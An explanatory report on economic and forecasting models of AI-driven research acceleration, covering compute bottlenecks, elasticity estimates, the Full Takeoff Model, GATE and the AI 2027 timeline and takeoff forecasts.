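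How much limited computing power would slow research depends on how well researchers can manage with fewer experiments. They could choose experiments more carefully, stop failing ones early, or learn from small models what they now learn from large ones. If those methods work badly, the supply of chips limits the pace of research, and an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would end soon after it began.

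### The ceiling on research speed

Economists often represent two inputs that can partly replace each other with this formula:

*R* = [α*L*^ρ + (1 − α)*K*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*R* is total research effort, as in the research equation. *L* is research labour, human and AI combined, and *K* is the computing power available for experiments. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters relative to computing power. If *L* and *K* both start at 1, adding 1% more labour raises *R* by about α%. The exponent ρ, which can't exceed 1, sets how easily one input replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), is the same at every level of *L* and *K*, so the formula is called "constant elasticity of substitution".

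As ρ approaches 0, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula becomes *L*^α × *K*^(1 − α). Every doubling of labour then raises *R* by the same percentage, so *R* can grow without limit. If ρ is negative and *K* is fixed, *R* has a ceiling. Suppose the weights are equal, *K* stays at 1 and ρ is −1. The formula reduces to 1/(0.5/*L* + 0.5). As *L* grows, 0.5/*L* approaches 0, so *R* approaches 2 but never passes it. With *K* at 1, the ceiling for any negative ρ is (1 − α)^(1/ρ).

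| ρ | Elasticity | *R* when *L* = 10 | *L* = 100 | *L* = 1,000 | *L* = 1 million | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

When λ is 1, *R* is also the speed of research relative to the start, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Increasing the elasticity from 0.67 to 0.83 raises the maximum speed-up from fourfold to 32-fold. With ten times the labour, however, the speed-ups are 2.3 and 2.8, which are hard to tell apart.

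The ceiling also depends on the relative weights of labour and computing power. At ρ = −0.2, it is 32 with equal weights, about 8 if labour's weight is one-third, and 243 if labour's weight is two-thirds. Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds for computing power gives the lowest of these ceilings.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* puts this formula into the research equation and derives when software progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. If the elasticity is above 1, *r* must still exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, *r* must exceed 1/α, which is 2 with equal weights. If it is below 1, the acceleration eventually ends unless research gets easier as software improves. In that case, a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

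### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 yearly observations. Their method assumes that companies keep costs down, and so use more computing power per employee when wages rise relative to the price of computing. The size of that increase shows how easily computing power can replace employees. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing and computing power per employee rises by 2%, the elasticity is 2.

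They ran the calculation in two ways. In the baseline version, *K* is the computing power a company uses for research. In the other, *K* is the number of "frontier experiments" it could run, meaning experiments about as large as its biggest training runs. They calculated this number by dividing research computing power by training computing power. If a company's models come to need ten times as much computing power to train, the company can run a tenth as many frontier experiments on the same research chips.

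| Data used | Elasticity, raw computing power | Elasticity, frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Adjusted price of computing | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The main estimates have standard errors of 0.34 and 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers could not speed up progress at all without more experiments. The other version of the study implies no ceiling on how much they could speed it up.

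The two versions lead to different conclusions from the same history. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which suggests that they were substituting computing for staff. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments instead of replacing them with staff, which suggests that the experiments were essential. The choice between these conclusions depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

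Neither version is secure. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure. The frontier version has worse data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs whose relationship they wanted to measure. An error in the ratio would not bias either estimate if it were the same every year, but if the true ratio changed over time, it could bias both.

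The last row of the table, which deserves more attention than the paper gives it, adjusts the price of computing for better algorithms. Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, as cheaper chips do, so the true price of computing may have fallen further than chip prices have. With this adjustment, the baseline estimate falls below the threshold, to 0.89. With equal weights, that still allows research to become about 300 times as fast. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which Whitfill and Wu wrote with Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, describes the 2025 findings as inconclusive.

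### The case for a tight limit

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* grants that a software-only explosion might be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. It rejects that assumption, mainly because inputs in other parts of the economy tend to complement each other. One study of US manufacturing put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. According to Epoch AI, an elasticity that low would make an explosion "fizzle out" before efficiency had improved tenfold.

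Davidson could not tell where the tenfold figure came from, but one way to reach it is through the research equation. Progress accelerates only while *r*, multiplied by the percentage gain in *R* from 1% more labour, exceeds 1. With equal weights, that gain starts at 0.5%, and when ρ is negative it shrinks as labour increases. So with *r* below 2, progress slows from the start. Even if *r* were 3, near the top of the published ranges, acceleration would stop once efficiency had risen fivefold at an elasticity of 0.7, 32-fold at 0.83, and about a thousandfold at 0.91.

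Epoch AI adds two pieces of indirect evidence. Among the kinds of software it had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't show that labour can't replace them. Epoch AI also points out that programmers had automated much of the coding in research, first with software libraries and then with language models, without any explosion in scientific progress. It said it knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, but still thought a software-only explosion should be considered unlikely by default.

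In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes research by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab. Josephson reports that the algorithmic improvements that most raise ability in large models also take the most computing power to find and validate. This finding favours Whitfill and Wu's frontier version.

There is also a way for chips to limit progress that has nothing to do with experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of initial training by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. Some improvements, in other words, pay off only at large scale. They give an extreme example in which

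*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *C* is AI ability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used in training. The term min(*A*, *T*) is whichever of the two is smaller. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until *T* grows. Suppose *A* has been above *T* for years. An analyst who measured algorithmic progress in the usual way, as *C* divided by *T*, would find it growing exactly as fast as training computing power and might expect it to continue on a fixed stock of chips. It would stop at once. No number of AI researchers could help, however cleverly they designed their experiments.

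### Davidson's reply

Davidson answered the argument from manufacturing in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He had heard that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15. If labour and computing power are weighted equally, these estimates imply that unlimited labour could speed up research by a factor of between about 2 and 100. Davidson thinks AI research is probably less constrained than that, and gives several reasons to distrust the comparison with manufacturing.

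The strongest objection is that the estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while an explosion would multiply it by many factors of ten. It is hard to estimate ρ from a twofold change. With equal weights, doubling labour raises *R* by 33% when ρ is −1, by 40% when it is −0.2, and by 41% when it is 0. Telling the last two apart would take extremely good data, yet adding labour alone can raise *R* at most 32-fold when ρ is −0.2 and without limit when it is 0. No one has tested whether ρ stays constant over the range an explosion would cover.

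Estimates that cover longer periods also tend to find weaker bottlenecks, possibly because firms redesign production around whatever has become plentiful. This normally takes years, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research in days or weeks. Most estimates measure the effect of more workers, whereas AIs doing research would also become smarter and faster, a kind of improvement that factory data don't cover. In a small survey, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

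Davidson next argues that *K* would not stay fixed, because research needs experiments and more efficient software lets the same chips run more of them. Doubling both inputs in the formula doubles *R*, whatever ρ is. If software gains increased researchers and experiments equally, the bottleneck would disappear and the condition for acceleration would again be *r* > 1.

A sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that better software does not make these more numerous because it also makes the frontier models more advanced. Davidson answers that researchers may learn to extrapolate from experiments that use ever smaller fractions of a company's chips. He also notes that over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run therefore fell sharply, but progress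 in algorithms did not slow down. This is strong evidence against an elasticity of zero, at which fewer experiments would have meant slower progress. It is weaker evidence against an elasticity of 0.7, because the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same decade and could have made up for some of the loss.

The final estimate depends more on judgement. After talking to AI researchers about what unlimited labour could do, Davidson thought a maximum speed-up below 10× was implausible and one below 30× somewhat implausible, and concluded that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Converting a maximum speed-up into a value of ρ this way assumes that labour and computing power have equal weights. If labour's weight were one-third, a maximum of 10× would correspond to a ρ of −0.18 instead of −0.3, so the same judgements would support a different range.

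Forethought describes the choice between −0.2 and 0 as unimportant until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The table only partly supports this. With a hundred times the labour, research is 6 times as fast at −0.2 and 10 times as fast at 0, but with a thousand times the labour, it is already three times as fast at 0 as at −0.2. Davidson put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, where an explosion means a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware.

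### Evidence from 2026

An experiment could measure the elasticity directly. Ho and Whitfill had proposed assigning computing budgets at random, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies also randomise labour or, more cheaply, vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is for a company to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with double the researchers, double the computing power, or both. The survey could give a useful estimate of α but would help little in estimating ρ, because managers would have to distinguish a 40% gain from a 41% gain. Asking about a hundredfold increase would make it much easier to distinguish between values of ρ, but managers have no experience of such an increase.

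Cunningham and colleagues also propose avoiding ρ by measuring how much research effort rises with each gain in AI ability. Using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and taking *r* to be 1, they calculate that acceleration could sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15%. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points, and Anthropic engineers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. That estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high, implies a rise of only 9% a point. It also measures labour rather than total research effort. With equal weights and an elasticity of 1, four times the labour gives only twice the effort, or about 4% a point. However, Cunningham and colleagues expect the true value to be rising, so a low average over that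 period doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) provided evidence from inside a company. Lorica (2026) summarises the main findings in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

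In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that a doubling of speed from extra labour rules out the strongest bottleneck views. Labour had grown faster than before while computing power had not, so on those views the extra labour should have made little difference. Davidson changed his view only slightly, however, because he had always found a later bottleneck more plausible.

The formula supports that caution. With equal weights and fixed chips, doubling the speed of research takes 4 times the labour if ρ is 0, 4.5 times if it is −0.2 and 5.8 times if it is −0.5. At −1, no amount of labour is enough. A true doubling would therefore rule out −1, but choosing among the other values would require measuring the increase in labour much more precisely than staff surveys can. If research actually became only 1.4 times as fast, −1 would also be possible, with 2.3 times the labour.

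Computing power may not have held steady either. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power for experiments. This is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as an explanation. Tadepalli applies a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, and finds that counting the extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. If labour and computing power for experiments had both doubled, progress would have doubled at any value of ρ, so the episode would not be evidence about whether one can replace the other.

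Running AI researchers also takes chips that could be used for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. With a fixed stock of chips, a company that increases *L* by running more AI researchers must reduce *K*, unless its software also becomes more efficient.

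## Automation that spreads task by task

In the research equation, AI does all the research from the start. In practice, companies hand tasks over to AI a few at a time, and people do the rest. Research can therefore speed up long before automation is complete, but the tasks that people still do limit how much. A model in which AI reaches "human level" at a single moment leaves out this period, when AI may already be helping to build its successors.

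### The tasks that people still do

Charles Jones, who published the research equation in 1995, later studied partial automation with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. Their 2017 paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treated AI as the latest stage in two centuries of automation. In their model, machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest. The formula with the exponent ρ combines these many tasks into output. They make ρ negative, so doing far more of one task can't make up for doing too little of another.

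In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol noticed that industries with fast-rising productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while services that improve slowly take up a larger share. Growth then depends, in the words of Aghion and colleagues, on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks and does as much of each as people did. People can then put twice as much work into the other half, so output doubles. It rises further if AI does more of its own tasks than people did, but only up to a ceiling. If ρ is −0.5, an elasticity of 0.67, that ceiling is the cube of the first gain:

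| Share of tasks automated | Output if AI only matches people on each task | Output with unlimited AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 1 million times |

The ceiling disappears when all tasks are automated. The same arithmetic applies to research effort, so a laboratory that has automated 90% of its tasks still has a maximum speed.

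Automating a fixed share of research tasks raises the level of output but usually not its long-run growth rate. Growth stays higher only if automation continues. If machines take over 1% of the *remaining* tasks every year, the ceiling in the last column rises by about 3% a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, the economy approaches complete automation over centuries while growth settles at about 2% a year and workers still earn two-thirds of all income.

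Once machines do every research task, output reaches infinity at a finite date, provided that existing ideas help at least a little in finding new ones. Partial automation can also cause an explosion if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1. The ceiling then disappears, and automating half the tasks in both production and research can be enough.

Aghion and colleagues wrote that they had no strong view on how quickly automation would spread, so they tried different paths. Whether growth stays steady or explodes depends heavily on which path is assumed. A forecast has to tie the share of automated tasks to something measurable.

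### The Full Takeoff Model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, tied the spread of automation to effective compute. His Full Takeoff Model tracks the effective compute in the largest training run, which is software quality times computing power per dollar times dollars spent. The model converts that number into the share of cognitive tasks that AI could do, weighted by their economic value in 2020. A task counts only if using AI for it would be profitable and organisations could adapt their work within a year.

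Davidson's best guess, which builds on Bio Anchors, was that training AI to do all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms, and training it to do 20% of them would take 10^32. Takeoff in this model is the time needed to close this 10,000-fold gap in effective compute and to have enough chips to run the resulting AI in place of people.

There is little evidence about the size of the gap. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which suggests a gap of about a factor of 10^5. Differences in brain size and IQ among people suggest a factor of only 10 to 100. However, that comparison treats intelligence as a single scale, and AI's speed and memory might let it do a fifth of all tasks long before it could do the rest. Davidson considered any factor from 10 to 10^8 plausible.

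Investment determines how quickly the gap closes at first. Investment grows at roughly recent rates until AI can do 6% of tasks, worth about $3 trillion a year. Investors then "wake up" to AI's potential. The largest training run's share of the world's AI chips triples every year until it reaches a cap, while total spending on AI chips doubles every three years. Human research effort also grows faster, by 17% a year for hardware and 25% for software. The model converts this effort into progress using returns to research of about 5 for hardware and 1.25 for software.

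AI then takes over some research tasks. Its contribution multiplies that of humans, so if larger budgets double hardware research and AI doubles it again, the total is four times as large. Some tasks always need equipment or, in software research, computing power for experiments, which limits the gain. Better chips and software raise effective compute, which lets AI do more tasks, and the cycle repeats. AI also enlarges the economy, which pays for bigger training runs.

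Without help from AI, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so growing by four orders of magnitude takes 8 years. Modelling human investment in more detail lengthens the estimate to 12 years, and including AI's help shortens it to 5.

A rough calculation shows why AI's help matters so much. It starts from the 8 years and assumes that the automated share of tasks rises steadily from 20% to 100% as effective compute grows, and that AI only matches people on each task. Progress is then twice as fast when AI does half the tasks and five times as fast when it does 80%.

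| Share of tasks automated | Years without AI's help | Years with AI's help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% to 40% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 40% to 60% | 2 | 1.0 |
| 60% to 80% | 2 | 0.6 |
| 80% to 100% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 8 | 3.2 |

The total falls by a factor of 2.5, about the same effect Davidson found in the full simulations. The match is partly luck, because the calculation ignores research getting harder and applies AI's help to spending as well as research. In a model where human-level AI arrives all at once, all 8 years would pass at human speed and the acceleration would begin only afterwards.

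Davidson also ran a Monte Carlo simulation. Among the runs that reached full automation by 2100, the median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and 80% lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. The median date of full automation was 2043. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, on the model's website, gives medians of 3.6 years and 2045 instead.

Takeoff is shorter in the simulations than in the best-guess run, where it takes 5 years. One reason is that the simulations exclude inputs that imply AI was already automating a noticeable share of work, which reduces the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. Another is that they allow for AI research being easier to automate than other work. In that case, AI has already taken over much of its own development by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the wider economy. The median takeoff is 4.3 years when measured on research tasks alone.

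The three years refer to what AI *could* do. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that if AI is safe to use, its actual use would take about ten years to spread from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, because regulation, resistance from workers and ordinary caution would slow adoption. He expected fewer such delays within AI research. He also thought superintelligence would probably arrive less than a year after full automation, since AI would multiply the labour available for software research more than tenfold.

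### What changes the date and what changes the speed

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where users can change the model's parameters. Davidson also published a ranking of the parameters by how much each affects the speed of takeoff, moving one at a time from a cautious value to an aggressive one. The training requirement for full automation had the largest effect, followed by the gap, λ (which sets how much faster research goes with more researchers), and the returns to software research.

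Most of the important parameters change both the date and the speed, but not always in the same direction:

| Change | Date of full automation | Length of takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median training requirement cut from 10^36 to 10^31 | 2043 to 2033 | 2.9 to 1.7 years |
| Faster software progress before AI helps | 2 to 5 years earlier | Shorter |
| Smaller gap, with the same requirement for full automation | 3 years later | 2 years shorter |

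In the last row, full automation is equally difficult but the gap is smaller, so AI that can do 20% of tasks must be harder to build. That AI arrives five years later and has less time to help with research, which delays full automation by three years. Therefore, if two people agree about how hard full automation is, the one who expects a faster takeoff may also need to expect full automation later.

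The extent to which AI can make up for less training by thinking for longer comes closest to changing only the date of full automation. It ranked seventh for its effect on speed, but including it brought full automation forward by about five years in Davidson's best-guess scenario. One reviewer found that lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delays the date by about as much, but that is an extreme change, because doubling the number of researchers would then speed up research by only 7% instead of 62%.

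### A strange result in the code

A user of Davidson's model might think that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more effective compute than he assumed, but keep his estimate for the easiest fifth. They would raise the requirement for full automation to 10^39 and the gap between 20% and full automation to 10^7, which keeps the requirement for 20% at 10^32. The investor wake-up in the model would then come about two and a half years earlier, even though the user hasn't assumed that easy tasks are any easier.

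A critic traced this to a few lines of code. The program takes the seventh root of the gap and uses powers of it to set every other threshold. For 20% of tasks, it divides the requirement for full automation by the seventh power of that root, for 10% by the power 8.5, and for 5% by the power 9.5. These are the thresholds before and after the user's change:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Davidson's best guess | After the user's change |
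| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |

Widening the gap also spreads out the thresholds below 20%, so the threshold for automating 5% of tasks falls about twelvefold. The critic rewrote the code to make the lower thresholds fixed fractions of the 20% threshold. With that change, takeoff in this example lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

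Davidson replied that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, they are probably bunched together below it too, other things being equal. That is a sensible guess for a user with no other information, but the user in the example has some and cannot enter it by changing the parameters. Davidson had also written that he expected the distance from 1% to 20% to be at least about as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, but the code makes it at most half as large.

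The critic also objected more broadly to the rule that a slower takeoff means earlier full automation. The rule holds in the model if a user changes only the gap, but whatever slows takeoff could also delay full automation. For example, practical obstacles might widen the gap and also make it harder for AI to replace people in research. The critic kept the training requirement unchanged, widened the gap to 10^7, lowered ρ for research from −0.5 to −1.25 and removed the option of thinking for longer. With these settings, takeoff was slower and full automation came later.

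This is the problem of correlated beliefs, which also affected The Uncertain Future. Davidson's simulations include correlations between some parameters, but a rule found by changing one parameter alone ignores them. The rule is still useful for working out what the model implies, but as a claim about the world it needs a separate argument that whatever slows takeoff wouldn't change the other inputs.

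### The case for a slower takeoff

AI's record in games is one reason to think the model is too fast. AI took decades to cross the range of human ability in chess, Go and checkers, and Davidson acknowledges that this casts doubt on any forecast that it will do so on most valuable tasks in less than ten years.

He suggests several possible explanations. Progress in those games relied on older methods, investment grew more slowly, and AI wasn't speeding up its own development. The full human range also includes beginners, and the much narrower range among professional players is probably a better comparison for jobs. The gap could also be near the top of his estimates.

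A large gap alone would not reconcile the model with the games. If effective compute grew by half a factor of ten a year, crossing a gap of 10^8 would take 16 years without AI's help, and perhaps six or seven with it. Anyone who expects takeoff to last decades must also think that effective compute will grow more slowly or that AI will contribute less to research. Investment seems the most convincing explanation, because the model predicts calendar time, and spending on AI has grown much faster than it did during most of the history of computer chess.

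Davidson's model also leaves out the time needed to gather training data, deploy new systems and move people to other work. He allowed for these delays by making takeoff about 30% longer in general. But he added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, because progress might come in a sudden jump. His overall median stayed at three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than twenty years.

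### How new data moved the date

Davidson's best-guess settings on the website first gave full automation in about 2040. With updated inputs, the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, such as John Crox's corrected date of 2030.

The largest correction was to the rate of software progress. Davidson had called his assumption conservative and warned that faster progress would bring the date forward. The best-guess scenario also had investors starting to spend much more in about 2034, but the surge began within months of the draft report's release in early 2023.

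Faster growth also shortens takeoff. At the 10.7-fold annual growth that Crox used, effective compute grows 10,000-fold in a little under four years, even without AI's help. If that help still cut the time by a factor of 2.5, takeoff would last about a year and a half. But the new data don't test the 10,000-fold gap or the figure of 10^36 operations for full automation.

### GATE and the choice of how much to invest

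Davidson described his assumptions about investment as "hacky". Spending in the Full Takeoff Model grows at one set of rates before investors recognize AI's potential and at another afterwards, and no one in the model weighs costs against benefits. Epoch AI, which had programmed that model, later built one in which investment is a choice.

In *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption now and investment in chips, research and other capital. The planner tries to maximize the total value of consumption over time, counting later consumption for less. Building chip factories faster costs more per chip, so the planner can't expand production instantly.

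The planner also divides computing power between training larger models, which lets AI do new kinds of task, and running more copies, which supplies more "digital workers" for tasks that AI can already do. GATE uses Davidson's idea of the gap but with a simpler curve, on which each tenfold increase in effective compute automates the same additional share of tasks. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, described it as a model of how AI turns labour into something an economy can accumulate, like machinery.

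GATE's results are extreme. The world economy grows by 23% in 2027 in the default scenario, according to *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode with sceptical hosts. Potlogea and Ho (2025) reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the best level of AI investment for 2025 in the model was $25 trillion. That is fifty times the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. With median parameters, full automation arrives in 2034.

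These figures show what would be worth doing under the model's assumptions, not what companies will do. By default, the planner knows in advance how much effective compute full automation needs and that the investment will pay off. Real investors don't know this, and they can't capture all the benefits of their research. Users can switch on two additions that tend to reduce investment, one for uncertainty about how much computing power automation needs and one for benefits that investors ignore. Neither represents competition between companies, which might lead them to invest more or to hold back a product.

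*GATE* also leaves out shortages of training data, which could make its dates too early, and technological progress outside AI, which could make its growth forecasts too low. Including that progress would often make consumption infinite at a finite date, which the planner's calculation cannot handle. *GATE* is also a poor guide to what happens after full automation. Training has value in the model mainly because it automates more human tasks, so the planner stops training new AI once no such tasks remain.

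Potlogea and Ho found explosive growth in more scenarios than they had expected. They also warned against adding bottlenecks to a model just to get a more believable answer. Bio Anchors drew a similar suspicion, that Cotra would have adjusted it until its date sounded reasonable. Economists disagree so widely that almost any answer has supporters. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) compares forecasts in which AI adds from 0.1% to 30% to annual growth over a decade, with Epoch AI's forecast the highest.

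GATE's date of 2034 is close to the dates from the updated Full Takeoff Model, but this agreement is weak evidence for either model's dates. Both models measure progress in effective compute, base the requirement for full automation on the method of Bio Anchors, and use Davidson's idea of a gap. If AI's ability to do new tasks depends mainly on something other than effective compute, such as training data, both models' dates could be wrong for the same reason.

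## The AI 2027 forecasting models and the criticism of them

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. The models behind the story start from the tasks that AI can already do, not from effective compute. The group released these models and the code to run them, so outsiders could check the work in unusual detail.

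*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading company would first have a "superhuman coder". Such an AI would do the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and the company could run 30 copies of it for every human engineer on 5% of its computing power. A separate model covers the takeoff from superhuman coder to superintelligence.

### Two models of the wait for a superhuman coder

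The time-horizon extension model continues METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, using the length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. That length was 15 minutes in early 2025, and the forecasters' central estimate of its doubling time was 4.5 months. Lifland's central guess for the task length a superhuman coder must manage was 10 years of human work, and Jurkovic's was six weeks. Lifland chose such a high figure because METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and because the people who set the human times were often new to the code. The model adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better systems than the ones they release. It then shortens the wait to account for AI speeding up research in the meantime.

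The "benchmarks and gaps" model begins with RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. Each forecaster guesses when AI will match the best human scores on it, and then how many more months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to get from that AI to a superhuman coder. The model divides this remaining progress into seven gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback. The central guesses for the gaps add up to 43 months for Lifland, 33 for Jurkovic and 75 for professional forecasters from FutureSearch. Unlike The Uncertain Future, this model correlates its inputs, so a run with one large gap tends to have other large gaps.

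Both models produce a probability distribution by Monte Carlo simulation. These are the medians, with 80% ranges:

| Forecast | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time-horizon extension | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | – |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Adjusted for factors outside the models | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

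The forecasters' final dates are later than the models' dates because, as *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* explains, it is hard to include every factor in a model. Both groups thought something the models left out might cause a long delay.

In every model, 2027 was one of the most likely years, even where the median was later. A distribution with a long tail of late dates can peak in 2027 but have a median of 2030. In a podcast interview (AXRP, *50*, 2026), Lifland recalled that when the team began writing, the story's timeline matched the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's median was later by the time of publication, but everyone on the team still thought 2027 was at or near the most likely year.

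*Comments on AI 2027* objects that people are bad at guessing which abilities a job requires, so forecasters who list gaps tend to discover new ones after AI has crossed those on the list. One reply was that people had once made this mistake about chess, but that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the goal. The model does include a gap for unknown difficulties, which Lifland set at 5.5 months and FutureSearch at 14.7 months, but there is little evidence for either figure.

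### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, assumed that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that training compute then stays fixed. For each later stage, they estimated how long human researchers would need without AI's help, and how much AI would multiply their pace at the beginning and end of the stage. The multiplier rises exponentially in between. If humans would need *Y* years and the multiplier rises from *a* to *b*, the stage takes

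*Y* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) / ln(*b*/*a*) years

| Stage | Human-only years | Multiplier | Months with AI's help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 |

A superhuman AI researcher matches the best human researcher but is faster and cheaper. A superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than the best human researcher, and a superintelligence has that advantage over humans in every cognitive task. With the central values, 118 years of human research takes about ten months. The full simulation gives a median of about a year, and its 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

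The figure of 19 years comes from a rule about diminishing returns, under which each equal gain in ability requires total research to grow by the same proportion. In the central case, the field has done 10 years' worth of research when AI matches a company's median researcher, and AI matches the best one after 5 more years' worth, so total research has grown by half. Kokotajlo and Lifland define the next step as twice as large, so total research must grow by half twice more, from 15 years' worth to about 34, a difference of 19. This implies an *r* of about 4, whereas Davidson's latest estimate was 1.2. They argue that estimates like Davidson's mostly measure how much less compute new algorithms need to match old abilities, and so give too little weight to abilities that the old algorithms could never have reached.

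The multipliers have a weaker basis. For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways fast, cheap coding would help, multiplied the estimated gains together, and settled on 5. The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, but they rejected that figure because it "feels too high" and used 25 instead. They based the 25 mostly on informal surveys, including one in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster a company would progress with only its best people. The simulation treats the multipliers as certain. Halving all of them would double the ten months.

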